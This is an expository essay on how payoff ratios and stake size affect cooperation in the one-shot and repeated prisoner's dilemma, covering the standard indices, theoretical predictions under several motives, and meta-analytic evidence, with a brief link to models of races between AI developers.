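# Payoff ratios and stake size in the prisoner's dilemma, and what they imply for models of AI races

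## The game, its payoff ratios and three meanings of "relative"

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Social scientists and philosophers use the game as the simplest model of a conflict between individual and common interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other.

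There are two ways to change the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. One is to alter their proportions, for instance by raising only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The other is to multiply all four by the same number, which changes the stakes but keeps the proportions the same. Which of these changes affects cooperation is an empirical question. It matters for AI because modellers can describe rival developers with the same game, in which a developer cooperates by taking time over safety and defects by rushing ahead. Suppose the prize for leading in AI and every other payoff grow tenfold. If cooperation depends only on proportions, caution is no harder to sustain than before, and anyone who wants more of it should look at what a developer gains by rushing while its rival is cautious, compared with the value of joint caution. If the size of the stakes also matters, the developers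 could become less cautious just because there is more to win.

### The matrix and the argument for defecting

A conventional set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a letter. T (temptation) is the 5 that a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is the 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 for mutual defection, and S (sucker) is the 0 for cooperating against a defector.

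If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. Two players who both follow this reasoning earn 1 each, though they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S, so it still holds if the 5 becomes 500 or 3.01. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also requires no comparison between the two players' payoffs, since each player needs to know only their own. The payoff ratios and the amount at stake are therefore irrelevant to someone who cares only about earnings in a single encounter.

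Payoff sizes matter because many people cooperate even though defecting would earn them more, including when they are anonymous and will never meet the other player again. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) suppose that such players weigh their own earnings against other considerations, such as what the other player receives. If so, a larger gain from defecting should lead more of them to defect. Gächter and colleagues state the payoffs as sums of money and make no claim about how money relates to utility, the value a player places on an outcome. This distinction matters when stakes rise, because ten times the money need not be worth ten times as much to the person who receives it.

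Researchers often add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest joint earnings. It holds in the matrix above, since 6 is more than 5. If T were 7 instead of 5, two players could take turns exploiting each other and average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get by cooperating every time, and a "defection" would no longer be obviously uncooperative. Many published experiments break this condition. Mengel's (2018) meta-study, *Risk and Temptation*, includes 73 games in which players had no lasting partner. Gächter and colleagues counted 66 of these that satisfy the strict order of payoffs and only 36 that also satisfy the second condition.

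### Playing once and playing again

In a one-shot game, the players meet once and their choices affect only that round's payment. In a repeated game, the same two people meet again, and a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing their own choice alone, and mutual defection is the only such outcome in the one-shot game. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds and did not always defect, which looked like a failure of the theory. John Nash replied that behaviour over a hundred rounds shows little about what is rational in one. He also distinguished games with a known last round from games that may end after any round with some fixed probability. In the second kind, he noted, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect for ever.

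Repetition makes payoff ratios harder to interpret because the same matrix can create different incentives in different rounds. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points in any round. In the last round it has no later consequences, but in the first it may forfeit many rounds of mutual cooperation. This is why Gächter and colleagues confined themselves to one-shot games. Some laboratories compromise by having participants play many games, each against a new partner. That removes the motive to keep a particular partner friendly, but experience can still affect play because a participant whose first partners defected may cooperate less with later ones.

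Experiments that vary the payoffs can use a within-subject design, where each participant plays several versions of the game and the experimenter compares that person's choices across them, or a between-subject design, where each participant plays only one version and the experimenter compares groups. Gächter and colleagues used both designs on the same eight games. They recruited 162 students and 160 online workers for the within-subject study. Each participant was to play all eight games and learned no outcomes until the end. The between-subject study had 1,609 online workers, about 200 for each game.

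A within-subject design needs far fewer people than a between-subject one. But almost nothing except the payoffs changes from screen to screen, so participants may feel they ought to respond to them. Seeing several games side by side also draws attention to differences in payoffs that someone who saw only one game would have no reason to notice. An effect that appears only in within-subject experiments may therefore arise partly because participants compare the games.

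### The indices

Gächter and colleagues use three of the many measures proposed for summarising the incentives in a matrix, all taken from Mengel. The temptation index, (T − R) / T, is the gain from defecting against a cooperator as a share of T, here 2/5 or 0.40. The risk index, (P − S) / P, is the loss from cooperating against a defector as a share of P, here 1/1 or 1.00. The efficiency index, (R − P) / R, is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection as a share of R, here 2/3 or 0.67.

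The K-index goes back to *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rapoport, 1967). The index combines all four payoffs into one number, (R − P) / (T − S), which measures how mild the conflict is. We should expect more cooperation when it is higher. In the running matrix it is 2/5, or 0.40. Two companion measures are greed, (T − R) / (T − S), which is 0.40 here, and fear, (P − S) / (T − S), which is 0.20.

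K, greed and fear are tied together. The distance from the worst payoff to the best is the sum of three steps:

T − S = (T − R) + (R − P) + (P − S)

Dividing both sides by T − S gives 1 = greed + K + fear, or K = 1 − greed − fear. In the example, K is 1 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.40. If K stays the same, any increase in greed must therefore be matched by an equal decrease in fear, and vice versa. A game with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0 also has a K of 0.40, but its greed is 0.20 and its fear is 0.40, the reverse of the example. A player worried mainly about exploitation has more reason to defect in this second game, while a player drawn mainly by the highest payoff has less. Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which players cooperated at different rates in games with the same K.

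The last pair of ratios expresses temptation and loss in units of R − P, the amount mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. The normalized gain, g = (T − R) / (R − P), is the temptation to defect, and the normalized loss, l = (P − S) / (R − P), is the loss from being exploited. Here g is 2/2 = 1.0 and l is 1/2 = 0.5, so a player who defects against a cooperator gains exactly as much as mutual cooperation adds, and a player who cooperates against a defector loses half as much. These two ratios also determine K, since K = 1 / (1 + g + l) = 1/2.5 = 0.40. The condition 2R > T + S becomes g < 1 + l.

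Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner’s Dilemma Indexes*, compared the indexes in the literature and found that many which look different are mathematically the same. That left six families, which they connect with prosociality, greed, fear and risk. No index they tested against data explained more than 7.57% of the variation in cooperation.

The indices are also hard to change one at a time. Raising R from 3 to 4 in the running matrix increases efficiency from 0.67 to 0.75 but also lowers temptation from 0.40 to 0.20, so if people then cooperate more, either change could be the reason. Only T and S can each be changed without affecting more than one of temptation, risk and efficiency.

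### Multiplying and adding

Stake size is the absolute amount the players play for. Multiplying every payoff by ten gives 50, 30, 10 and 0, which raises the stake size without changing their proportions. Adding ten to every payoff instead gives 15, 13, 11 and 10, which can be used to test how sensitive the indices are to where zero is set.

| Index | Formula | Original | Every payoff × 10 | Every payoff + 10 |
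|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | (T − R) / T | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Risk | (P − S) / P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Efficiency | (R − P) / R | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| K | (R − P) / (T − S) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Normalized gain, g | (T − R) / (R − P) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normalized loss, l | (P − S) / (R − P) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greed | (T − R) / (T − S) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fear | (P − S) / (T − S) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

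Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each formula and cancels. Scale invariance is the further claim that behaviour also stays the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. Only experiments can settle whether that is true.

Adding ten to every payoff changes some indices but not others. K, g, l, greed and fear are ratios of differences between payoffs, so they stay the same. Temptation, risk and efficiency divide a difference by a payoff, so they shrink. This situation is common because many laboratories pay participants a fixed fee for showing up. Someone who receives a fee of ten and then plays for 5, 3, 1 or 0 takes home 15, 13, 11 or 10. The choice is the same, but the temptation index is 0.40 without the fee and 0.13 with it. Gächter and colleagues therefore suggest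 that normalized indices may be better for comparing studies with different fees.

The zero payoff in the running matrix is a problem for the risk index even without a fee. Because S is 0, the index equals 1 whatever the value of P. If P rises from 1 to 2, a player who cooperates against a defector forgoes 2 points instead of 1, and the normalized loss rises from 0.5 to 2, but the risk index does not change. Subtracting one point from every payoff in the running matrix makes P equal 0, which leaves the risk index undefined.

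A percentage gain from defecting therefore depends on where zero is set, and means little unless that is stated. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2015), the working-paper version of the meta-study, describes temptation as the "percentage gain" from defecting against a cooperator. In the running matrix, the index puts that gain at 40% of T. Measured against R, the payoff from cooperating, the same 2 points are a gain of 67%. Including the fee lowers the two figures to 13% and 15%, which are equally valid.

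### Three senses of "relative"

The common claim that people respond to relative rather than absolute payoffs can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the first sense, a payoff is relative to the other payoffs in the same matrix. All eight indices are meant to measure this. If cooperation depended only on relative payoffs in this sense, a game for $50, $30, $10 and $0 would produce as much cooperation as a game for $5, $3, $1 and $0.

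A payoff can also be relative to what the player has met before. Fifty dollars looks large after a run of games for five dollars and small after a run for five hundred, so multiplying the stakes by ten could change behaviour or leave it alone, depending on the player's history. Vlaev and Chater's *Game Relativity* found a similar effect: the cooperativeness of the preceding games, as measured by K, influenced participants' choices and predictions in the current game. Part of the effect was a pull towards earlier choices and part was a contrast with earlier games. Participants learned the result of each game before playing the next, so their partners' behaviour may also have contributed. A later experiment, reported in *Context effects in games* (Vlaev and Chater, 2007), mixed very cooperative with very uncooperative games and found that the order changed the cooperation rate, though the contrast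 appeared only from one trial to the next. Both experiments concern the mildness of the conflict, and people may not judge amounts of money in the same way. The results are still a reason to separate within-subject from between-subject evidence on stakes, because only participants who see several stakes in an experiment can compare them there.

Finally, a player's gain can be relative to the rival's. In the running matrix, a lone defector finishes 5 points ahead of the rival, and players who make the same choice finish level. Someone who cares only about the lead is indifferent between mutual cooperation at 3 each and mutual defection at 1 each, so the game becomes a plain contest rather than a dilemma. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the defector's lead to 50 points but leaves every ratio in the matrix unchanged. Some models of AI races include concern for relative gains in this sense.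 This concern is part of what the players want, and no index computed from one player's four payoffs can show whether they have it.

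## What theory predicts when every payoff is multiplied

If the four payoffs are utilities, multiplying them all by ten leaves behaviour unchanged by definition. If they are sums of money, the effect depends on what the players care about, because some motives for cooperating persist at higher stakes and others do not.

### Utilities and money

Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. The difference is the expected cost of cooperating:

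cost = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

In the running matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with q at 0.5, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, a difference of 1.5. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number k multiplies both averages by k. The difference becomes 1.5k, but the better choice stays the same. The factor k also cancels out of the comparison if the game is repeated and the player discounts payoffs from later rounds.

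Expected utility theory applies this calculation to utilities instead of money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to infer a person's utilities from choices between gambles. Those choices do not determine the zero point or the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by ten therefore changes the unit but not the preferences. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that this change preserves every best reply and every Nash equilibrium, but that it leaves behaviour unchanged only if the player cares about nothing except the stated payoffs and the player's choices do not depend on their numerical form.

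No experiment could refute scale invariance for utilities. If people behaved differently after the multiplication, that would only show that the numbers were not their utilities. For money, invariance is a testable prediction, because multiplying the payoffs changes how much players can earn. It can fail if players care about something besides their own earnings, if ten times the money is not worth ten times as much to them, or if they perceive numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale.

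In the one-shot game, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so a purely selfish player who makes no mistakes and prefers more money to less will defect however large or small the payoffs are. If payoff ratios or stakes do affect how often people cooperate in this game, some players must have another motive or be making mistakes.

### Fixed and proportional motives

Suppose a player attaches a fixed moral worth of 2 to cooperating, in the same units as the money. Gächter and colleagues list motives of this kind among the possible explanations of their results, including warm glow (the satisfaction of having cooperated) and the conviction that cooperating is right. The player cooperates at scale 1, where cooperating costs 1.5, and defects at scale 10, where it costs 15. The switch comes at a scale of about 1.33, where the cost reaches 2. In a population where moral worth varies from person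 to person, cooperation would fall gradually as the stakes rise.

People also repay kindness, a motive that Matthew Rabin modelled in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). If both players care enough about each other's kindness, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, observe that cooperating counts as fully kind in this model whatever mutual cooperation pays. Multiplying every payoff therefore raises the money a player gives up by cooperating without raising the value of repaying kindness. When payoffs are large, Rabin's equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria, which here means mutual defection. That result depends on how the model combines money with kindness, and need not hold if kindness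 matters more when the sums are larger.

A later paper, *Fairness in Repeated Games*, applies the same idea to games with large total stakes but very small stakes in each period. In some of these games, players can cooperate in every period even though the number of periods is finite. In such a model, the stakes of each decision matter more than the total stakes.

The effect of concern for the other player's payoff, by contrast, does not depend on scale. Cooperating raises that payoff from 0 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from 1 to 5 if they defect, an average gain of 3.5 when q is 0.5. Someone who values each dollar for the other player at w dollars of their own will cooperate if 3.5w exceeds their own average loss of 1.5, which means w must exceed 0.43. At scale 10, 35w must exceed 15, so the threshold is still 0.43. Charness and colleagues trace the weight w to the economist Francis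 Edgeworth, who called it the coefficient of effective sympathy.

The threshold depends on what the player expects the other to do. If the player is sure the other will cooperate, w must exceed 2/3, because cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If the player is sure the other will defect, w need only exceed 1/4, because cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. A player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. Charness and colleagues note that models of this kind can then have three equilibria, and that in the only symmetric one both players randomise. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change these thresholds.

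Many people presumably have both kinds of motive. A player with a moral worth of 2 and a w of 0.3 would cooperate until the payoffs were multiplied by about 4.4. Without the concern for the other player, the limit would be 1.33. An experiment that only doubled or tripled the stakes would therefore make this player look unresponsive to them.

Changing R alone does little to distinguish the two motives. Raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the cost of cooperating from 1.5 to 1 and the threshold for w from 0.43 to 0.25, so cooperation should increase under either motive. Raising T from 5 to 6 as well, while leaving P at 1 and S at 0, distinguishes them better. The cost then stays at 1.5, so a player with only a fixed moral motive has no reason to change. But the other player's average gain rises to 4.5, which lowers the threshold for w to 0.33.

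### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, suppose that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who are behind. With two players, the utility function is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount the other is ahead) − β × (amount the player is ahead)

Here α is at least as large as β, and β is at least 0 but less than 1. A lone defector in the running matrix earns 5 and finishes 5 ahead, an outcome worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is worth 3. Someone certain that the other player will cooperate therefore prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.4. Someone certain of defection defects, since cooperating would mean both earning less and falling behind. For beliefs in between, dividing the utilities by T − S gives the condition for cooperating:

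q(β − greed) > (1 − q)(α + fear)

In the running matrix, greed is 0.40 and fear is 0.20. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes neither value, and α and β are traits of the player, so the predicted choice stays the same. Fehr and Schmidt's own condition for cooperation is also unaffected by scaling. In their version of the game, each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a common pool. Doubling the endowment doubles every payoff but leaves the condition unchanged, because the endowment does not appear in it.

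This condition is hard to meet. With q at 0.5, β would have to exceed α by more than 0.6, but the model does not allow β to exceed α. A player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, two of the values Fehr and Schmidt use, cooperates only if q is above 6/7, or about 86%. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. Cooperation then depends heavily on what players expect others to do, which could change with the stakes. If people expect others to defect when more money is involved, inequality-averse players will cooperate less at high stakes even though their preferences are scale invariant.

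Invariance also depends on the model being linear in money and in inequality. Fehr and Schmidt chose linearity for simplicity and concede that it may not be fully realistic. But they regard the pattern of mostly near-equal offers in the ultimatum game as robust even at high stakes. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In an Indonesian experiment they cite, 66% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum when it was 40,000 rupiah, and 57% were when it was 200,000, about three months' income. The share fell from 83% to 74% when the sum rose from $10 to $100 in an American experiment, and from 75% to 69% when a Slovak experiment raised the stakes 25-fold. All three declines are modest, and the Indonesian and American groups had fewer than 40 observations each. Proposers may also offer an equal split because they fear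 rejection, so these figures are weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma.

### The value of money and existing wealth

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more dollars. Power utility expresses this by raising money to a power below 1, such as by taking its square root. Exponential utility uses the formula 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money and a higher a makes the value of extra money fall faster. Both rise with money, so neither gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, but both affect how players with other motives respond to stakes.

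If both players value money by its square root and q is again 0.5, a player who puts a weight on the other's utility needs a weight above 0.51 to cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every utility by √10, or about 3.16, which cancels and leaves the threshold unchanged. For a player with a fixed moral motive, the utility given up by cooperating rises 3.16 times instead of ten, so cooperation still falls as the stakes rise, but more slowly.

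Under exponential utility, multiplying the money by ten has the same effect as multiplying a by ten. If a is 0.1, the weight needed to cooperate rises from 0.41 at scale 1 to 0.51 at scale 10, so someone with a weight of 0.45 stops cooperating. But the weight needed is close to 0.43 at very small scales, so raising tiny stakes to scale 1 makes cooperation slightly easier. Adding the same sum to every payoff has no effect on this player, because it multiplies all the utility differences by the same factor.

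Existing wealth breaks the invariance of power utility, because the experimenter multiplies the payoffs but not the player's savings. Like a show-up fee, wealth adds a constant to every outcome. For a player with $100 and square-root utility, facing another player in the same position, the threshold is 0.43 at scale 1 and 0.42 at scale 10. It moves noticeably only when the stakes are large compared with wealth, reaching 0.46 at scale 1,000. If people count their savings, the diminishing value of money is a poor explanation for a large change in cooperation between games for $5 and games for $50. If they consider only the money in the experiment, power utility predicts no change for this motive.

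### Noisy choice

Players may also cooperate by mistake. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes err, and expect others to do the same. In the common logit version, a selfish player's probability of cooperating is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × cost))

The precision λ measures how reliably the player chooses the better option. At a λ of 0 the player is equally likely to choose either option, and as λ increases the probability of cooperating approaches zero. In equilibrium each player's belief q equals the other's actual probability of cooperating, p. For the running matrix with a λ of 0.4, p is about 37%. Multiplying the payoffs by ten reduces p to about 2%, because the same mistake now loses the player ten times as much. Predicted cooperation is therefore not invariant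 to the scale of the payoffs, and it falls as the stakes rise.

The formula depends only on the product of λ and the cost, so a tenfold increase in precision has the same effect as a tenfold increase in stakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, show the effect of precision in a game with payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0. Predicted cooperation is about 15% at a precision of 0.4 and close to zero at 4. A precision of 0.4 also gives a prediction close to the 20–25% cooperation in the later rounds of another experiment, but they warn that one precision need not fit different participants and payment methods.

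The prediction about stakes depends on how errors arise. Goeree and colleagues contrast logit with an older rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total expected payoff. With q at 0.5, the probability of cooperating is 1.5 / (1.5 + 3), or one third, at every scale. Adding ten to every payoff raises it to 47%. This sensitivity to added constants is one of their objections to the rule. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that without additional assumptions about errors the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this type. Goeree and colleagues reply that it makes testable predictions if the errors for each option are independent and follow the same distribution. One such prediction is that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma stays below one half. Selfish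 players making errors of this kind could not have produced the 60% cooperation that Charness and colleagues observed in one of their games.

When noise is combined with social motives, average cooperation can stay the same even though individuals change their behavior. Suppose half the players are selfish and half give the other player's gain a weight of 0.6, all with a precision of 0.4 and a q of 0.5. At scale 1, the selfish players cooperate 35% of the time and the others 56%. At scale 10, the rates are below 1% and 92%, because players in both groups choose the action they prefer more reliably. The overall rate is 46% at both scales. An experiment that finds no change in average cooperation therefore does not show that individuals ignore stakes. A within-subject design could detect individuals changing in opposite directions.

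### Predictions for ratios and scale

The table gives the predicted change in cooperation for three changes to the running matrix, assuming beliefs stay the same. Fixed moral motives and logit errors lead to the same three predictions, so a decline in cooperation at higher stakes would not by itself show which was responsible.

| Account | R rises from 3 to 4 | T and R each rise by 1 | Every payoff × 10 |
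|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no errors | None | None | None |
| Fixed moral worth | More cooperation | None | Less cooperation |
| Weight on the other's gain, linear in money | More cooperation | More cooperation | None |
| Inequality aversion, if q is high enough | More cooperation | More cooperation | None |
| Weight on the other's gain, power utility, no existing wealth | More cooperation | More cooperation | None |
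| Weight on the other's gain, power utility, existing wealth | More cooperation | More cooperation | Very little unless stakes are large relative to wealth |
| Weight on the other's gain, exponential utility | More cooperation | More cooperation | Changes; direction depends on the starting scale |
| Selfish, logit errors | More cooperation | None | Less cooperation |
| Selfish, Luce's rule | More cooperation | More cooperation | None |

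## What pooled studies show about payoff ratios

Most theories that allow cooperation in a one-shot game predict more of it when players give up less by cooperating. They do not predict how large the effect is or which of the four payoffs matters most. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can compare far more games than a single experiment.

### Risk and temptation in 96 studies

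Mengel pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants to separate the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. The participants came from six countries, according to her post on the LSE Business Review blog. She combined published experiments with new ones that she ran in the laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

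Each game entered her analysis with its average cooperation rate and its risk, temptation and efficiency indices. She analysed games between strangers separately from finitely repeated games, in which the same two players meet for a fixed number of rounds. For the 73 games between strangers she used a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the indices that comes closest to the observed cooperation rates. Gächter and colleagues reproduced it:

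predicted cooperation = 0.370 − 0.255 × risk + 0.003 × temptation + 0.291 × efficiency

For the matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that 31% of players cooperate. Raising the payoff for cooperating against a defector from 0 to 0.5 would lower the risk index from 1.00 to 0.50 and raise predicted cooperation to 44%. Cutting the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4 would lower the temptation index from 0.40 to 0.25, but predicted cooperation would change by less than 0.1 percentage points. Mengel therefore concluded that risk best explains the differences between one-shot games. Efficiency, which she included as a control, has a coefficient similar in size to the one for risk, and both are statistically significant at the 1% level.

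In finitely repeated games, by contrast, Mengel found that the temptation index best explains the variation. In her working paper, which covers 89 experiments, she also found that lasting partners cooperated more than strangers only when risk was high and temptation low. Temptation reduced cooperation less when players had more rounds ahead of them, which she considers consistent with players protecting a reputation.

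Men and women cooperated equally often overall, but women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high. A study that recruits mostly women should therefore find a steeper fall in cooperation as risk rises than one that recruits mostly men, even if both use the same games.

In the blog post, Mengel argues that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, and seldom out of greed. She concludes that policymakers would achieve more by making cooperation less risky, for instance through information campaigns or direct transfers, than by trying to reduce temptation. A payment to people who cooperate and are exploited would work like the extra 0.5 in the example above.

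The regression supports this advice less strongly than it may seem to. A higher risk index means a player loses more by cooperating against a defector, and players can respond to that loss without being afraid. Selfish players who sometimes err would do so. The advice also suits encounters between strangers better than continuing relationships, where Mengel found that temptation plays the larger role.

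### Which games count as prisoner's dilemmas

The result for risk also depends on which games are in the sample. Gächter and colleagues reran the same regression without the games that do not meet the usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the share of the variation in cooperation rates that the three indices explain, adjusted for the number of indices.

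| Games included | Number | Risk | Temptation | Efficiency | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) | 35% |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) | 24% |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) | 17% |
| T > R > P > S and 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) | 42% |

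Requiring T > R > P > S removes only seven games, but it shrinks the risk coefficient by 44% and leaves it significant only at the 10% level. In two of the seven, S is larger than P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. These games have two equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, and a purely selfish player may have good reason to cooperate. In the remaining five, P equals S, so a player who expects the other to defect loses nothing by cooperating.

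With positive payoffs, these seven games have a risk index of zero or less, while every true prisoner's dilemma has one above zero. The seven games therefore lie at one end of the scale, where a few observations can strongly affect the slope of a fitted line. If people cooperated often in them, that cooperation would appear in the regression as an effect of low risk, even though these games are not true prisoner's dilemmas.

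Mengel's example of a low-risk dilemma has the same feature. In the television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Mengel attributes the surprisingly high rate of splitting to low risk, since someone facing a stealer gets nothing either way. But P and S are both zero, so the risk index is undefined. The efficiency index is 1, its maximum when no payoff is negative, which could also explain why so many contestants split. A game with these payoffs would fail the requirement that P exceed S. It would also fail 2R > T + S, because two halves of the jackpot equal what a lone stealer takes.

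Adding the condition 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest joint earnings, removes another 30 games. The risk coefficient then shrinks to −0.045 and is not statistically significant. The extra 0.5 for an exploited cooperator would now raise predicted cooperation by about 2 percentage points instead of 13.

The smaller sample explains part of the lost significance. The standard error for risk doubles from 0.061 to 0.123, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.21. That range includes both zero and Mengel's original estimate of −0.255. For temptation, the standard error is so large that a coefficient would have to exceed about 0.62 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The estimate of −0.492 is not significant, but it is the largest coefficient in the table, so 36 games are too few to conclude that temptation has no effect.

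To check whether the small sample was the whole explanation, Gächter and colleagues analyzed the 30 excluded games separately. The risk coefficient in those games is −0.178, about four times as large as in the other 36, though also not significant. They suggest that the link between risk and cooperation comes mainly from the excluded games. When one player exploiting the other gives the highest joint earnings, a higher S both lowers the risk index and makes that outcome more attractive to someone who cares about the total. This is plausible, but the two coefficients differ by 0.133, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the two sets of games are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

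Efficiency has the most stable coefficient of the three indices, between 0.29 and 0.44 in every version, although in the 36 games it is significant only at the 10% level. The re-analysis therefore undermines the claim that risk matters most in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but does not show that risk is irrelevant. It does not cover Mengel's finding about finitely repeated games.

### Meta-analyses that use the K-index

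Larger meta-analyses have used the K-index, which is higher when the conflict is milder. Their main source is the Cooperation Databank, which Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues presented in 2022. It covers six decades of research published in English, Chinese and Japanese. The databank holds 2,636 studies from 78 societies, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Experts have coded the studies for 275 variables, and users can select studies and run meta-analyses on its website.

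Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) used the databank in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* to follow American cooperation rates from 1956 to 2017. They analysed 660 rates from 511 studies with 63,342 participants, most of them college students. In estimating the change over time, they adjusted for K, group size, communication and other features of the games. In one model, K has a coefficient of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.76). When they put back seven samples with extremely high cooperation, the coefficient in a similar model was 0.37.

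Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, studied the structure of the games directly. They pooled 2,340 cooperation rates from samples totalling 229,528 people and found a K coefficient of 0.887 (interval 0.708 to 1.065). The coefficient was 1.129 for the 1,638 rates from people who played with real partners rather than a computer or an imagined person.

These coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the cooperation rate. Raising R from 3 to 4 in the running matrix increases K from 0.40 to 0.60. If 40% of players cooperated before the change, the American coefficient of 0.44 implies that about 42% would cooperate after it, the coefficient of 0.887 implies 44%, and the one for real partners implies 45% to 46%. Mengel's formula gives a similar rise of 2.4 percentage points for the same change.

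All these effects are small compared with that of letting players talk to each other. Communication has a coefficient of 0.54 in the American model, enough to raise cooperation from 40% to 53%. In a simpler version of Jin and colleagues' model, K explained 1.8% of the variation in cooperation rates, communication 3.6%, and sanctions (rewards and punishments) 3.4%. K also mattered less when players could talk, with its coefficient in the full model falling from 0.887 to 0.19.

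The American and worldwide estimates do not confirm each other independently, because both draw on the Cooperation Databank and many of the same studies are probably in both. They also cover more than the prisoner's dilemma. At least 1,110 of the 2,340 worldwide rates come from public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much of their own money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally. Jin and colleagues calculated K for these games from the payoffs when everyone contributes and when nobody does, together with the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get. For n players who each receive m dollars for every dollar in the pool, this gives:

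K = (mn − 1) / (1 + m(n − 2))

With four players and an m of 0.4, K is 0.33. The amount of money each player starts with appears in all four payoffs and cancels out, so K is the same whether the players start with $10 or $1,000.

### Whether any of these studies compares ratios with amounts

No meta-analysis discussed here estimates the effects of payoff ratios and stake size together. Mengel's indices and K do not depend on the scale of the payoffs, so researchers can pool experiments that pay in different currencies, but the measures do not reflect the size of the stakes. The regression for her 73 games does not include the amount at stake as a separate variable, so it cannot show whether the amount matters.

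The databank studies come closest to testing stake size, because they record how participants were rewarded. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between studies that paid money and studies with hypothetical payoffs. Jin and colleagues also found no significant difference when comparing across studies. When they pooled 32 comparisons from 14 studies that had themselves varied payment, cooperation was 0.15 standard deviations higher with real rewards, but the confidence interval (0.002 to 0.301) barely excludes zero. They also used a machine-learning method to select the best predictors of cooperation. K was among the most important, and payment fell below the threshold for inclusion.

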